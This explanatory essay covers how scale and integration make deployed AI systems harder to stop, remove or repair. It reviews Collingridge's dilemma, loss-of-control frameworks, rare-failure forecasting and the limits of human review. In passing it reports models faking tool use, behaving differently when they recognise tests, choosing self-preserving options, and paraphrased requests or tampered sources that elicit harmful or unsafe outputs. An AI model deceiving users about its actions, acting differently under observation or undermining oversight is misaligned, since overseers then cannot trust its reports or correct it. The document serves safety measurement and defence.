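# How Deployment Scale and Integration Affect Control and Reversal of AI Systems

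## What it means to control and to undo a deployed AI system

Deployment begins when an AI system moves from its developer's tests to doing work for people, such as answering questions, ranking posts, approving claims, or writing and running code. A developer who finds a fault before then can retrain, delete or withhold the system without involving outsiders. After deployment, the same fault also involves users, customers, suppliers and sometimes regulators, and a correction has to reach every place the system runs. Research on this problem comes from safety engineering, the history and sociology of technology, and a newer literature on loss of control over AI, fields that have had little contact with one another. They share an interest in how the growing use of a system changes people's ability to correct or withdraw it.

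Policymakers tend to ask whether someone could just unplug an AI system that becomes dangerous. Often someone could. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that disconnecting a model on known hardware is a practical and effective safeguard, but note that it depends on somebody identifying the danger in time, tracing it to components within reach, and interrupting those components without causing something worse. They also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of, since other machines and people may already have acted on its output. The question of unplugging a system therefore includes whether anyone would notice the danger, who would give the order, whether the order would work, what would do the system's job afterwards, and what would happen to the damage already done.

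### Reach and integration

Two properties of a deployment affect control and reversal, and the word "scale" is often used for both. *Reach* is how much a system is used, counted in users, decisions, copies or places. *Integration* is how much other software, procedures and people rely on the system's output for their own work.

A general chatbot can have enormous reach and little integration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. For someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and birthday rhymes, losing it for an afternoon would be a small annoyance, even if a million others used it the same way. A model that forecasts electricity demand for the next few hours might be used in only one control room, by perhaps a dozen people. Losing it for an afternoon would be serious,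 because operators schedule power station starts using its forecasts, maintenance crews plan line outages around them, and nobody on shift is assigned to make them by hand.

Integration describes a system's present connections, which are distinct from the difficulty of leaving it. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) likewise lists infrastructure integration and path dependence (the tendency of early choices to narrow later ones) as separate mechanisms. Lock-in, where a poor system stays in place because switching is too difficult or expensive, is one possible result of integration. Integration can also grow while reach stays the same. If the recipe user starts drafting her firm's contracts with the chatbot, the number of users doesn't change, but her firm has a new dependency.

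### Four steps and three degrees

*Controllability* is the ability of the responsible people to notice what a system does, decide on a change, act on that decision and have the change take effect in time. Sienicki and Sienicki use a similar sequence (detect, understand, decide, intervene) and add that the steps can overlap, since an automatic limit may act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. Acting and taking effect are separate steps because an order can take hours or days to take effect when it has to pass through queues, copies or other firms' machines.

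There are three degrees of undoing a deployment. *Stopping* means the system no longer acts. *Removal* means the system is gone, and people either replace it or drop its tasks. *Repair* means undoing or compensating for the effects the system has already had.

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, to pay its suppliers. The agent reads about 600 invoices a day, matches them with orders and sends payment instructions to the bank. After an update, it starts to treat payment reminders as new invoices and makes 12 duplicate payments a day, averaging €1,500 each.

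Nobody notices the double payments until the accounts department reconciles its statements, 20 working days after the update. The finance director then takes two days to decide whether to halt the agent, because halting it would leave suppliers unpaid. An administrator needs only ten minutes to revoke the agent's access to the bank, but the change takes effect a day later because the bank has already accepted the next batch of payments. By then, 23 working days after the update, the firm has made 276 double payments worth €414,000.

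The agent has now stopped. Removing it takes more work, because the two clerks who used to enter invoices have left, and the warehouse software reorders stock only after it receives the agent's "paid" mark. The firm has to find people to enter the invoices and another source for the mark. Repairing the damage takes months. Most suppliers return the money, but one has since gone bankrupt, and two customers whose orders came late have moved permanently to a competitor.

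For a steady fault like this one, the loss before the stop takes effect is simple arithmetic:

L = r × c × (t_notice + t_decide + t_act + t_effect)

Here r is the number of failures per day, c is the average cost of each, and the t terms are the delays in days. Reach affects r. If a hundred such firms ran the same agent with the same delays, they would together lose a hundred times as much. Integration mainly affects the time to decide and the work of removal. The formula leaves out that work, as well as failures that spread or compound, where the loss grows faster than the delay. A kill switch, which is any prepared way to halt a system quickly, mostly shortens the third term, which was already close to zero in the wholesaler's case.

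Safety engineers look for weak points of the same kind. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists hazardous states that can lead to losses under bad conditions. In one, only automated components filter the monitoring data before a human controller sees it, which damages the first step. In another, the system operates too fast for oversight to detect a problem and intervene. In a third, the deployment has dependencies that prevent safe shutdown or rollback (a return to an earlier version).

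### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard account of why correction gets harder with time is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge started from the premise that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know of them and are able to change the technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes why these two conditions fail to hold at the same time. Early on, people can still control the technology but know too little about its consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. Its makers could easily have changed its design in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious decades later, change had become difficult, because technologies develop together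 and altering one means altering many others.

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic processes. Use therefore reveals harms and also makes the technology harder to change, but these results come partly from different kinds of use. Wide casual reach can expose a chatbot's faults while its users could still easily stop using it. The control-room model has only a dozen people to spot its errors, yet a whole schedule depends on its numbers. On this reading, the dilemma is most severe where integration is deep relative to reach.

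People who quote Collingridge's dilemma often leave out his proposed response to it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), found that the literature on responsible innovation cites him far more than it engages with his arguments. Collingridge thought that trying to forecast better was hopeless and that people should instead favour decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs, which they can remove quickly and at little expense. Genus and Stirling also draw from his work the advice to keep several options open, make performance less sensitive to error, manage entrenchment, and prefer many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. For the wholesaler, a corrigible arrangement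 might be as simple as reconciling the accounts every day. If that cut the time to notice the error from 20 days to one, the firm would make 48 double payments instead of 276 and lose €72,000 before the stop.

Thomas P. Hughes, a historian of technology, described how systems become harder to change in the same way over a longer period. In his theory of *technological momentum*, society shapes a young technical system, but the system increasingly shapes society as it matures. One of his examples was the German chemical company BASF, whose engineers built up plant and skill in high-pressure chemistry to make ammonia. They looked for further uses and moved on to methanol, then to petrol from coal. By 1933 this work had helped to draw the company, by then part of IG Farben, into an agreement with the Nazi government. The momentum came from payrolls, training and sunk capital. Ignorance plays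 a smaller part in Hughes's account than in Collingridge's, because an organisation may see where its system is heading and still find it hard to change.

People have changed entrenched technologies, which is an objection to both accounts. Collingridge's own example supplies a case. Governments began to take lead out of petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The phase-out shows that late control is possible, but it is weak evidence against the claim that late control is "costly and slow", because it took about half a century. The change seems to have been feasible because refiners could replace one ingredient while most of the surrounding system, including cars, roads and filling stations, stayed in place.

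Leaded petrol also counts against the other half of the dilemma, because public-health scientists warned against it in the 1920s, soon after it came on sale. Ignorance was therefore not the only obstacle to controlling it. Croy argues more generally that prediction comes in degrees. People in 1990 could foresee much more about the effects of electric cars than people in 1908 could about those of petrol cars, though they could not foresee everything.

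His argument about cost is a stronger objection to the remedy. Corrigibility has a cost, as Collingridge admitted, which depends on the expense of monitoring and errors and on how long correction will take. Nobody has these figures at the start. A planner in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring an air-pollution problem that nobody had foreseen. Croy adds that a pressing goal, such as a cure for AIDS, can make a less flexible path reasonable, and he settles for a weaker rule that some of the options under development should be corrigible. The wholesaler's case partly supports him. Paying a bill twice is a familiar accounting error, so the firm can work out what a daily check is worth. It could not do this for an error that nobody had thought of. Estimating these costs requires some rough foresight, and Collingridge was wrong to give up on it so completely.

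Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for AI policy. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, this one would hold even if AI systems stayed as easy to change as when they were first deployed, because harm can accumulate while governments wait.

### Deployment environments

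Whatever they can or cannot predict, organisations choose where to put a system and what to connect it to. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. The systems need the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. By *deployment environment* they mean a system's use case together with its technical and institutional setting, and they single out three features of it:

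- *Criticality* is the importance of the systems or processes with which the AI interacts, such as energy grids, financial systems or cloud platforms.
- *Access* covers the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, for example an internet connection or the ability to call outside software.
- *Permissions* are its authorisations to take specific actions, such as executing code or starting a financial transaction.

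*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on controlling an AI system's surroundings. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities, at which thresholds, would let a system escape control, but anyone can inspect what a system connects to. The playbook starts with the *deployment context*, which is the use case in its particular environment. A model that only scans and transliterates old documents for an army carries very different risks from a model in that army's targeting system, even though they share an environment. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, and *permissions* are its authorisations to use them. For example, a system may have technical access to a social media site and read the posts there, but lack permission to publish any. The playbook advises granting only the affordances and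 permissions that the task requires, and checking beforehand whether a failure could cascade through connected systems.

For the wholesaler's agent, the connection to the bank is an affordance, and the authority to pay without a countersignature is a permission. A rule requiring a human signature on every payment above €1,000 would narrow the permission without changing the affordance. Stix and colleagues doubt that such restraint will last, because they expect economic gain to push organisations towards wider permissions and more sensitive uses as systems improve.

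Both frameworks focus on what an AI system could do to its surroundings. They cover less about how people come to depend on the system, which limiting its permissions does not prevent. The control-room model might only read data and print a forecast, with no authority to operate anything, but it may still be the hardest thing in the room to switch off if the operators can no longer do their work without it.

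Control can be lost, then, without any system resisting it. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues distinguish the *active* loss of control in their scenarios, in which systems undermine oversight, from *passive* loss of control, which results from broad adoption and over-reliance. In the passive case, a system need not deceive anyone, copy itself or have a goal of any kind. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access to a system and still find it ever harder to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. The wholesaler's finance director had full authority throughout but hesitated for two days. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control was lost. That description fits dependence particularly well, since each step towards it, such as a clerk leaving or a report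 starting to draw on the model's output, looks routine.

Sienicki and Sienicki name independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested transition procedures as ways to make an interruption less damaging to organisations that depend on an AI system. *SoK* (2026), a paper on frontier AI in critical infrastructure, concludes that organisations must design, exercise and maintain human control, and must not assume they have it just because they have nominal authority to override the system. In the control room, that would mean having a shift occasionally make the forecast by hand while the system is working normally.

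## How rare failures become frequent as use grows

In the wholesaler's loss formula, r was the number of failures per day. For a system with many users, r is the chance that a single use fails multiplied by the number of uses per day. Training and testing can lower that chance, but the number of uses grows as more people use the system. For a leading language model, it can be a million times larger after release than in testing. A *tail event* is a failure so rare per use that ordinary testing is unlikely to show it. After release, such a failure can happen every day even though the system has not changed.

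### The arithmetic of exposure

Let p be the chance that one use ends in failure and n the number of uses. If uses fail independently of one another, then

expected number of failures = n × p

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The second formula holds because each use goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is very close to e^(−np).

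Suppose a model fails in one of every million uses on average. A developer who runs 10,000 tests should expect 0.01 failures and has about a 99% chance (0.999999^10,000) of seeing none. A service with a billion uses a day will produce about 1,000 failures a day. That volume is realistic, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day.

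The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. With the same p and a million uses a day, the service averages one failure a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is only about 63%, because some days have several failures and others have none. Angell and colleagues use this example in a footnote and treat the two figures as equal, which is accurate only when the expected number, np, is far below 1. The expected number matters more for harms such as wrong cooking times, while the chance of at least one matters more for usable instructions to make a weapon, because a single failure may be too many.

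A test run without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show that it is zero. If the true chance of failure is p, then m tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is about 3/m because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Ten thousand clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean tests, as many as the service's uses in three days.

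Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) ran into this limit with a small coding task in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, to write code that compares two secret tokens without its running time revealing anything about them. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test instead, because an attacker can learn about the secret by timing the comparison. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures from either the original model or the retrained one. By the rule of three, each could still have been failing up to 0.15% of the time, so the researchers could not tell whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts to find out by counting failures.

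### Forecasting from near misses

Most safety tests record only whether an answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed also measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might produce 999 refusals and one set of harmful instructions, which would suggest an elicitation probability of about one in a thousand. A developer can estimate this probability by repeating the query many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to give one particular harmful answer.

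The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, which becomes a straight line after a suitable change of scale. Writing q for a query's elicitation probability, their procedure has five steps:

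1. Convert each q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which rises as q rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the fraction S of all queries that score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to those ten points.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, which gives the score that one query in n should exceed: ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert this score back into a probability.

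Suppose a test of 1,000 queries suggests that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same factor, here by a third (from 6 to 4). The forecast is therefore 10^−2.67 (about 0.2%) for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^−1.78 (about 1.7%) for the worst in 100,000. Over 100,000 queries, the developer should expect users to send one that elicits the behavior about once in 60 attempts, even though the worst query in the test did so only once in 10,000.

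Jones and colleagues turn these values into several measures of risk. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, and roughly describes the most effective attack that users will send. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of the n queries, each asked once, produces the behaviour:

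1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

This is the exposure formula with a separate chance for every query. The resulting probability can be high even if each query is unlikely to succeed. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, each looks like a failed attack on its own, but the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99%.

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split the queries into small evaluation sets and much larger deployment sets, used the evaluation sets to forecast the worst-query risk in the deployment sets, and compared the forecasts with the true maximum. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000,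 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value.

Across all the settings tested for worst-query risk, some of which had only 100 evaluation queries, 72% of forecasts were accurate to within one order of magnitude. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and these errors are the dangerous ones because they give a developer false confidence. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

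Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that would indicate harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked on a different kind of failure, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under varied developer instructions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions may be weak evidence of what a model does in open-ended work.

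The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, that adversaries do not adjust their queries to the model, and that the line stays straight at larger scales. The deployment sets were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets, but a billion uses is a million times as many as a thousand tests. Jones and colleagues expect the forecast to carry over because the extra distance looks short on a logarithmic plot. They had no way to check this assumption about the shape of the tail at that scale.

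### Kinds of case that tests never contain

Near misses help only if the test set contains queries related to those that will fail. Suppose that a model behaves well on nearly everything but almost always fails on one unusual kind of query, which makes up a fraction f of all use. The chance that m tests contain no such query while N later uses contain at least one is

(1 − f)^m × [1 − (1 − f)^N] ≈ e^(−mf) × (1 − e^(−Nf))

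*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) derives this formula and calls the situation a hidden mode. In its example, one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. With a million tests, mf is 0.01, so the chance that the tests include no such prompt is e^(−0.01), or 99%. With ten billion uses, Nf is 100, so users are practically certain to send at least one and will send about 100 in all. Even 100 million tests would have a 37% chance of missing the problem. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 3/f tests, or 300 million, for a 95% chance of including at least one such prompt.

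The forecast by Jones and colleagues cannot reveal a hidden mode, because its line describes only the ten highest scores in the test set, which all come from ordinary queries. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better forecasting formula would not help either. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict how the model will behave on the rare ones.

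They tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050 others, only about eight times larger. Such an error can occur because the sample lacks some kind of prompt or because the tail bends away from the fitted line.

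Schwarzer and Niekum show that the same method tends to overestimate risk when the tail is perfectly straight. At the hundredfold extrapolation that Jones and colleagues emphasise, its average forecast would be correct for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. This margin does not make the method safe, because a hidden mode can exceed it by any amount.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and penalise the model for the gap between forecast and outcome. In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training to leak less cut it by a factor of less than 6. However, forecast accuracy alone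 is a poor training target. When they left out a safeguard and kept the same split throughout, the forecast improved partly because the model got worse, and the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also needs large sets of scored inputs, which developers often lack, and Schwarzer and Niekum have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Simulating a release with past traffic

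Developers of widely used models can take test queries from people's conversations with the previous model, which are a better source than the developers' own imagination. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast of the rate after release.

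The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the measurements from real use, while the other comparisons were retrospective. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time across all categories. In the categories that OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts also cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

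For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay exactly as common as with the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

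The simulation was least accurate for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real technical environments. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

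Using real conversations also reduces a bias that more testing cannot remove. Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, so the p that a developer measures may differ from the one users face. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rates for simulated conversations were close to those for real ones.

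Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of producing it even once, but a service with a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures. Williams and colleagues also searched for entirely new kinds of misbehaviour, with a detection threshold of roughly 0.003%. A behaviour just below that threshold could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

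### Sampling from a less safe copy

Past traffic gives a realistic mix of queries but has too few samples to reveal the rarest failures. *Importance sampling* instead takes a single query and estimates how often the model's answers to it go wrong, even if a failure would normally take thousands or millions of attempts to appear.

Angell and colleagues first showed that a single answer per query is a poor test. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any special tricks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they used the usual random sampling and collected 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

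To avoid drawing 10,000 samples each time, they make a less safe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity in a direction that weakens refusals. They sample from this version and then correct for the change:

estimated probability = (1/k) × sum over k answers of [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the original model would write answer x, Q(x) is the same probability for the less safe version, and h(x) is 1 if a judge rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the less safe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely under the original. Out of 500 samples from the less safe version, about 50 are harmful and each counts as 0.001, so the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original directly would probably have found no harmful ones.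 In the paper's experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to much rarer events. The method retrains the copy's weights step by step to make the event more likely, and it can start without any examples of the event. For simple events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, such as certain words appearing in the output, it was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, even with training included. The estimates were still imprecise. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The models tested were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such estimates takes enormous numbers of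 samples.

Reichherzer and colleagues build their less safe copy by reversing the change that safety training made to the model. They measure the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolate back to the trained model. In 37 of 41 comparisons, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. Each measurement used about 1,000 labelled answers, and the estimates reached rates as low as about one in 100,000. All the tests used short coding tasks and one model.

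Their results also show that importance sampling can underestimate the failure rate when a task has several ways to fail, because the less safe copy does not always fail in the same ways as the original. In one task, none of the original's failing programs appeared among the copy's failures, and the importance sampling estimate was about 1% of the true failure rate. Extrapolation from the same samples gave an estimate that was only 31% too high. Here the hidden mode is among answers instead of queries. An auditor has no warning of it, because finding out which failures are missing would require the direct count that importance sampling is supposed to replace.

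The judge that decides which answers are harmful can also make mistakes. If one answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure. Reweighting does not remove this error, because misjudged answers that the original model often writes keep their full weight. The reliability of a claim that some harm occurs less than once in a million uses therefore depends on the judge's accuracy.

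### Shifting use, adaptive attackers and linked failures

All these estimates are based on a particular pattern of use, and people change how they use a system after its release. Williams and colleagues note that new applications, world events, added tools and seasonal habits may make forecasts from past traffic less accurate. For common misbehaviour, the loss of accuracy seems modest. When they replaced recent traffic with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

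Rare failures are more sensitive than averages to differences between test and deployment queries. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew their test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks in the password game and their deployment prompts from the other families, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two patterns of use can be almost identical by standard statistical measures, yet their worst cases can differ without limit if the deployment is large enough. A new kind of query that makes up one use in a billion hardly changes any average, but it will appear about ten times in ten billion uses. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic after release. This is easier if access widens in stages, so that the first users' queries arrive while total use is still small.

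Attackers can deliberately repeat or reword a query to get a harmful answer. If a query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, someone who sends it about 7,000 times has an even chance of at least one success. Rewording works faster. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat any safeguard. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from roughly one in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful paraphrase. An attacker who finds such a wording can publish it, and thousands of people may then use it on the same day. The p in the exposure formula then depends on what attackers have learned, which a test before release cannot measure.

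Shared wordings also break the assumption that uses fail independently, as do faulty updates and other shared components. Dependence doesn't change the average number of failures, but it changes when they happen. If failures are independent, p is one in a million and there are a billion uses a day, the daily count is rarely more than 100 away from 1,000. Suppose instead that a fault is active on only one day in 1,000, and on that day causes one use in 1,000 to fail. The long-run average is the same, but there are a million failures on the day the fault is active and none on the other days. The rule of three doesn't help here, because a million tests run on a day without the fault amount to little more than one test of whether it is active. A developer who tested for a week before release would have a 99% chance of missing the fault, however many queries the tests contained. When the fault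 became active, a team able to handle 1,000 reports a day would face a million in one day.

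## Whether human review and skill keep pace with automation

The harm a failure does depends partly on how soon someone notices it. Organisations that deploy AI systems usually rely on people to notice failures. In some, a reviewer approves each action before it takes effect, and in others, reviewers check a selection of actions afterwards. Both methods depend on human attention, which costs far more to expand than software output, and on the reviewers' skill, which may fade if a machine does most of the work.

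### The limit on what reviewers catch

Suppose a system takes V actions an hour, and each goes wrong with probability p. Reviewers check k randomly chosen actions an hour and recognise a bad one with probability s. On average they catch k × p × s failures an hour, so

expected time to the first caught failure = 1 / (k × p × s)

The volume V does not appear in this formula. Meanwhile, the system produces V × p failures an hour. Multiplying this rate by the expected time gives

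expected failures by the first catch = V / (k × s)

If five reviewers each check 20 actions an hour, k is 100. If one action in 10,000 is a failure and the reviewers recognize every failure they check, they will catch the first one after 100 hours on average, whatever the volume. By then, the system will have failed 10 times at 1,000 actions an hour, or 1,000 times at 100,000 actions an hour. In the wholesaler's loss formula, the time to notice stays the same while the number of failures per day grows a hundredfold.

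The failure rate p has dropped out of the second formula. If a developer makes the model ten times safer, it fails a tenth as often, but reviewers need ten times as long to come across a failure. The safer model does less harm per hour, yet the number of failures before the first catch doesn't change. To lower that number, an organisation needs more reviewers, more accurate ones, or a better way of choosing what they look at. (Users may also report failures themselves, which the formula leaves out.)

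When a person must approve each action in advance, delays grow as the number of requests approaches what the reviewer can handle. If a reviewer can answer 100 requests an hour, and requests arrive at random and vary in difficulty, the standard queueing formula gives an average time to an answer of 1/(100 − a) hours, where a is the number of requests an hour. That is 1.2 minutes at 50 requests an hour, 6 minutes at 90 and an hour at 99. Above 100, the queue grows until requests slow down or the organisation drops the check, as the Australian government did when it automated welfare debts in its Robodebt scheme. In automated trading, orders execute faster than a person can react, so a person cannot approve each one.

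### False alarms

Even when software monitors every action and passes only suspicious ones to a person, false alarms can create a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose a system takes a million actions a day, of which ten are bad, and the monitor catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive about 10,000 false alarms along with the ten true ones. At three minutes per alarm, checking them takes about 500 hours, or a full day for more than 60 people.

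The monitor still helps a great deal, because it reduces the number of actions reviewers must look through to find each bad one from 100,000 to about 1,000. By the formula above, this cuts the failures before the first catch by a factor of 100. But the number of alarms grows with the number of actions, so a hundredfold increase in volume would cancel this gain.

For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only one harmless action in 100,000. A stricter threshold may achieve this but miss some of the ten. Adding a second monitor with its own 1% error rate would leave about 100 false alarms if the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. If both are similar language models that wrongly flag the same harmless actions, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

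A reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms in a row has learned that dismissing is nearly always right, and will probably look less carefully at the next one. *SoK* includes this kind of alert fatigue in a hypothetical case from an electricity grid. An attacker tampers with a source that an AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. The operator, tired of alerts and short of time, accepts the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure.

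### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software development is a good place to measure the limits of human review, because companies record both output and review. A developer submits a change as a *pull request*, colleagues review it, and someone merges it into the shared code. If the change is faulty, a developer can *revert* it by making another change that undoes it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

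| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
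| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Careful review therefore stayed roughly constant, much like the fixed k in the formula, and the extra work went into quick approvals and automated checks.

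Waiting times followed the same pattern. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received written human comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to closure. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell again because a growing share of changes bypassed this kind of review.

Several results do not fit a pessimistic reading. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. After merging AI-written changes, developers were busier in general, but their bug fixes did not increase relative to new features. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. Since the target was set, they also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review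 to closure, so reviewers were evidently not giving code less scrutiny because AI had written it.

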